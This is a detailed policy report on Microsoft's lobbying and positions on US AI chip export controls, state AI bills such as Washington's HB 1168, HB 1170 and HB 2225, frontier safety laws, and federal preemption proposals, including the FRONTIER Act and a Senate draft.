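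The approval was awkward for the White House because President Trump had said such chips would not leave the United States, as Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia's top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) pointed out. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025), a senior Microsoft executive called the licence a "first step" towards approvals for other American companies and possibly G42. The Commerce Department soon allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

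These amounts show roughly how tight the old caps would have been. The White House counted the caps in chips about three times as powerful as an A100. Microsoft's September licence covers the equivalent of roughly 19,000 of those chips, well under the Emirates' cap of 50,000. G42's purchase alone would probably have exceeded the cap, unless G42 had first won trusted status. Smith was therefore right that a fast-growing market could soon reach its limit, although Microsoft's shipment would not have done so.

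### The GAIN AI Act

While Microsoft was seeking permission to ship chips to the Gulf, senators were trying to slow chip sales to China. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced data-centre chips to American buyers before exporting them to China or any other country under a US arms embargo.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced it separately in November with five cosponsors, including the Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Introduces GAIN AI Act*, 2025). Warren argued that American start-ups should not have to wait behind Chinese technology giants for chips (Senate Banking Committee, *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) told Congress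 that exports should be allowed only if they caused no backlog at home.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 November that Microsoft had publicly endorsed the bill and that officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff they supported it. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* and several other outlets repeated the story. Anthropic also backed the bill, while Meta and Google had taken no position, according to Business Recorder's *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025). All these accounts rely on the Journal's report, so Microsoft's support is likely but not certain. Microsoft is not known to have published its own case for the bill, so its reasons mostly have to be inferred.

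Nvidia objected that the bill would interfere needlessly in the market, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned in a 2025 letter to Congress that compliance could halt legitimate sales indefinitely. Both had sales to protect, but the warning was plausible. When American demand exceeds supply, an American buyer nearly always wants the next chip, so a right of first refusal can work much like an export ban.

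White House officials urged Congress to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). The House's defence bill had no matching provision, and the final package left GAIN out. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Senator Jim Banks' office said in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the rule adopted GAIN's "core principles".

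### Microsoft's interests in the two disputes

Microsoft's positions on both measures were predictable from its commercial interests. The diffusion rule limited its growth abroad. GAIN would have given it priority over Chinese buyers for scarce chips, while Nvidia would have lost sales. Nvidia opposed both measures, which threatened its exports.

The bill's corporate backers favoured a clause that would let "trusted entities" export chips without a government licence, according to investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025). Microsoft would have been a natural candidate for that status, which could also have spared it licence applications like those it made for the Emirates.

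Both positions also fit the policy argument that the United States should sell AI freely to friendly countries and keep the best chips from China. Smith had made that argument before GAIN existed, and he was willing to accept security standards that cost money to meet. Those standards would have cost Microsoft less than most companies, though, because it had already met strict conditions in the Emirates. Microsoft may well believe the argument, but neither dispute required it to give up much business to support it.

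### Export law and Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide because of a cybersecurity risk. Weeks later, officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6 and limit early access to partners the government had vetted. By 9 July Fable 5 was back on sale and OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6.

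Smith thought the government had been right to act on an urgent risk. He told Nolan that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable, Anthropic refused, and they turned to export controls because they had no other regulatory tool. In that context, he complained about "regulation without transparent or complete rules". The government had not published the standard it applied to either company, or its criteria for choosing trusted partners. A June executive order had set up only a voluntary review of models before release.

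Legal experts doubted that the order would have survived a court challenge. Export controls were designed for goods and technology that cross a border, but Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet. Even the diffusion rule had not restricted that kind of access.

Foreign politicians took the withdrawal as a warning about depending on American technology. Smith thought they had misread it, since the government had wanted to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the model. But he accepted that it had damaged confidence, and said foreign customers would not buy without "certainty of supply". He had made the same argument against the chip caps in 2025. Microsoft again had a direct interest, because it sells access to other companies' models abroad, including Anthropic's in the Emirates.

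Smith told Nolan that frontier models needed to be assessed before release and that the government should regulate with a light touch. He did not say which agency should assess them or whether that agency should be able to refuse a release. His October proposals went a little further.

### Remote access and the December defence bill

Chinese companies can use advanced chips without importing them by renting them in data centres in other countries. To address this, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

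This rule would be a better test of Microsoft's motives than GAIN was, because it applies to cloud computing, Microsoft's own business. The company has taken no known public position on it. How much Microsoft would lose is unclear, since that depends on how much computing it rents to Chinese customers abroad.

Congress is considering further limits. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed three chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the last approval needed to attach them. The bills are the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act. China had denounced them in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to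 Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

The AI Overwatch Act, also sponsored by Banks, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users gain remote access.

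Microsoft is not known to have taken a public position on any of the three bills. Its reported support for GAIN suggests that it would welcome the protection for American supply. But GAIN would have given buyers such as Microsoft a right of first refusal, while the AI Overwatch Act would leave judgements about supply to the Commerce Department.

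## State AI bills and federal preemption

Congress has passed few laws on AI, so the states have written most of the rules. They enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Microsoft has publicly supported a few state bills, including a facial recognition law in Washington, its home state. For most of the recent state bills, the available evidence is about the positions of trade associations, which are not necessarily Microsoft's. The company has taken no known public position on the 2026 proposals in Congress to override state AI laws, but one association it belongs to wants federal AI rules to override state rules on the same issue.

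### How Microsoft lobbies the states

In January 2026 Humphries's office advertised for a director to run its lobbying in the eastern states (Microsoft, *State Government Affairs, Senior Director*, 2026). The director would manage employees and outside consultants, lobby legislators and state executives, work with coalitions and interest groups, and prepare Microsoft's leaders to testify. The advert lists AI among the issues. The director would also help the staff who sell Microsoft products to governments, so Microsoft may be lobbying a state on its AI rules while also supplying it.

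Federal lobbying reports reveal little about state bills, so the evidence has to come from witness lists, letters, news reports and Microsoft's own statements.

Those statements are most detailed in Washington state, where the company publishes an agenda for the legislature. *A look at the 2024 Washington state legislature* (Microsoft, 2024) lists AI as one of the company's five priorities for that year. The next year's agenda (Microsoft, 2025) was mostly about housing, education, transport and the state budget. In it, Microsoft encouraged the state government to use local AI expertise but took no position on any AI bill.

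Smith also lobbied Washington State lawmakers in person, going to Olympia in February 2026 to talk to them about affordability, taxes and infrastructure. In an interview there for TVW's *Inside Olympia* (2026), he discussed the state's role in regulating AI and predicted that adoption of the technology would take two or three decades.

### Three earlier bills

Washington's facial recognition law of 2020 is the clearest case of a state passing the kind of AI law Microsoft wanted. Smith had been asking for rules on the technology since 2018. The law requires state and local agencies to publish a report before they use facial recognition and, in most cases, to get a warrant before using it for ongoing surveillance. Its sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft at the time. Smith praised the law when the governor signed it, but the American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium.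 The law covers government agencies, so private businesses could keep using the technology much as before.

California's AB 3211, a 2024 bill, would have required AI companies to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and required large platforms to show users which content was AI-made. A trade group that represented Microsoft opposed an early version as unworkable. Within a few months, after legislators amended it, Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe wrote letters supporting the bill, according to TechCrunch, which saw the letters. The bill died without a final Senate vote.

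SB 1047, also from California in 2024, would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The shutdown requirement resembled the safety brake Microsoft had proposed a year earlier, but it was not limited to models controlling infrastructure. Several technology associations opposed the bill, but Microsoft's own position is unclear.

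### The frontier safety laws

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower safety laws for frontier models. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main duties for large developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
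| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

It is unclear whether Microsoft supported or opposed any of these laws during debate. Their requirements overlap with the incident reports and outside evaluation that Smith asked for in October 2026, but Microsoft could want those requirements and still prefer that Congress impose them.

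### Training data in Washington state

Washington's House Bill 1168 would have required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contained personal information. A developer that failed to comply would have owed $5,000 a day. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1168* (2025) records that the technology committee approved the bill by eight votes to five. The Association of Washington Business, the Washington Technology Industry Association (WTIA), the retailers' association and TechNet, a national network of technology executives, sent witnesses to oppose it. Opponents wanted the legislature to wait for its AI task force's report.

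No Microsoft witness testified at that hearing, but Transparency Coalition's *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025) blames the bill's defeat partly on lobbying by Microsoft and Amazon. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped with the bill, so it was well placed to know who opposed it but was not neutral. Its claim is plausible but unproven, because it offers no letter, meeting or named lobbyist as evidence.

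The bill died on 28 February 2025, when the House Appropriations Committee let a deadline pass without voting on it. Its cost alone may have been enough to stop it. The attorney general's office expected enforcement to cost $1.6 million over the first two years, and the state faced a budget shortfall of at least $10 billion.

### Labels for AI content

House Bill 1170 got further. It concerned labels for AI-made images, video and audio, much like AB 3211, and changed a great deal on the way. In the January 2026 version, described in Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2026), large AI companies had to:

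- provide a free tool for checking whether their systems had made or altered a file
- offer users a visible label
- put a hidden label in every file, with the company's name and the version of the AI system.

Opponents told the committee that people can remove watermarks, so labels would give users a false sense of security. They also objected on free speech grounds. Amy Harris of WTIA was one of the opponents. OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026) reported industry complaints that the definitions were too broad.

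Harris opposed the bill again at a Senate hearing on 20 February. Four days later the committee removed the detection tool and the detailed rules for hidden labels from the bill. Companies would still have to include data showing a file's origin, but only as far as was "commercially and technically reasonable", and fines could not exceed $100,000 per company. *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) describes these changes. On 27 February Harris and TechNet's witness testified in favour.

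Washington's Senate passed the bill 46 to 3, and the House agreed 55 to 38 (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170*, 2026). Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March. Washington Retail's *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) credits talks between the sponsor and business groups, including TechNet and WTIA, with improving the bill.

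Microsoft does not appear on any of the witness lists for HB 1170 and has no known public position on the bill. Its support for AB 3211 suggests that it could have accepted the final version, and perhaps a stricter one. But the legislature's reports do not attribute the associations' testimony to particular companies, so they cannot show whether Microsoft helped weaken the bill.

### Chatbots and high-risk AI

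Ferguson signed House Bill 2225 on the same day. From January 2027, operators of AI companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to software, and will have further duties towards minors. People can sue under the law, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026).

It is unclear whether the bill applies to Microsoft's Copilot. HeraldNet named Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini among the systems it would cover, but Hunton reports an exemption for general virtual assistants, which could include Copilot. Microsoft has no known public position on this bill either.

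A broader measure, House Bill 2157, would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems. CCIA testified against it on 14 January 2026, calling the bill's definitions vague and its duties costly for small businesses (CCIA, 2026). LegiScan's *WA HB2157* records that the technology committee scheduled a vote for 23 January but did not hold it. The bill died in the House. It is not clear that Microsoft is a CCIA member, so the testimony is not evidence of Microsoft's view.

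### Connecticut

In 2025 Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2, a wide-ranging AI bill, but the House never voted on it. CCIA opposed a successor, SB 5, at a committee hearing in March 2026. In May it asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it into law that year, Broadband Breakfast reported. As with the frontier laws, it is unclear what Microsoft did about either bill.

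### Microsoft's donations in Washington state

Microsoft has given more than $5 million of the $13.8 million raised by Washington Needs to Compete, a political action committee. The group ran a television advertisement during Seattle Seahawks games saying that "Olympia is broken". *Washington governor rips Microsoft over TV ad in leaked audio* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Governor Ferguson criticised the company for funding the group.

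There is no good reason to count this money as AI lobbying. Microsoft's earlier gifts to political groups in the state were about taxes. GeekWire reported that in 2025 the company pledged $1 million to one committee and gave more than $300,000 to another while opposing tax proposals that had included a payroll tax on large employers. The donations may still matter to AI bills indirectly, because legislators know which companies can pay for a statewide campaign. But that is true of any large donor, and there is no evidence that the donations changed a vote on AI.

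### The ten-year proposal

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from making any rules on a subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use this power, called preemption, to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. They put the ban in a budget bill that included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones.

The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the effort, reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ban. Somebody probably lobbied on Microsoft's behalf, but it could have been an association or an outside firm, and Microsoft may not have wanted the full ten years. The company's federal lobbying reports cannot settle either point.

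On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. In December President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing an executive order. It directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws his administration considered "onerous". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

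### One rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that a company selling the same AI model everywhere should not have to follow fifty versions of the same rule. In January, for example, HB 1170 applied to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that trained models above a computing threshold, but by March the test was a million monthly users. A company operating nationwide would have to check definitions like these in every state, and again whenever a legislature changed them. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this work more easily than small ones.

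CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on his assumptions that state laws slow adoption and that adoption raises output. It is not an estimate of what companies spend on compliance.

The count of 1,134 bills also makes the problem look larger than it is, because most failed and states often copy each other. HB 1168 closely followed a California law, so a company that had published its training data summary in California would have had little left to do in Washington state. The January version of HB 1170 would have accepted a detection tool built to comply with a similar law elsewhere.

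The states' main reply is that they act when Congress doesn't. Lawmakers in states with AI laws criticised the White House's March request, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called state legislators a "backstop" for holding technology companies to account. The states' argument is strong against a ban like the one in 2025, which offered nothing in place of the state laws, but weaker against a federal law at least as strict as theirs.

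The closest known statement of Microsoft's position comes from the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. In January 2026 the alliance asked for "preemption with precision", meaning that once Congress sets a national approach to an AI issue, that approach should displace state laws on the same issue (MLex, *Business Software Alliance calls for US AI law 'preemption with precision'*, 2026). On this principle, a federal law on frontier safety would displace SB 53 but leave Washington's chatbot law alone. That is far narrower than the ten-year ban. It also fits Smith's complaint in July that businesses cannot plan without rules. However, he is not known to have endorsed the alliance's wording, and Microsoft and its associations can diverge, as they did on AB 3211.

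### The House bill

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years but left state laws on AI use in place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would displace California's training data law and part of its law on content labels. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

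In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Carson objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. TechNet welcomed the draft as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

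Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. States could still protect consumers and minors. The Commerce Department could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

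*What They're Saying*, published by Lori Trahan's office, collected praise for the bill from research and advocacy groups. Microsoft is not among them, though its absence does not mean it opposed the bill. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

### The Senate draft and the new Congress

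Republican majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a different bill in the Senate. It would give AI developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes these terms, relying on a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. When it was published, the senators had not released a text or settled how much power the government would have.

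Microsoft has no known public position on the Senate draft, the June draft or the FRONTIER Act. The power to block a release would have a similar effect to the 2023 licensing plan, but through a different procedure. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough for the Senate bill to cover. If that list is complete, the bill would place few direct duties on Microsoft. However, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it would lose business if the government blocked one.

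Congress had passed none of these bills by the November 2026 midterm elections, and Democrats will control the House when the new Congress meets in January. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a floor for state laws, leaving stricter ones in force. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, as California does, New York could still impose a 72-hour deadline, which the July version's approach would not have allowed. Companies would get a common minimum standard but would still have to follow anything states added to it. That is less than the Business Software Alliance asked for in January, and Microsoft is not known to have said whether it would accept a floor.
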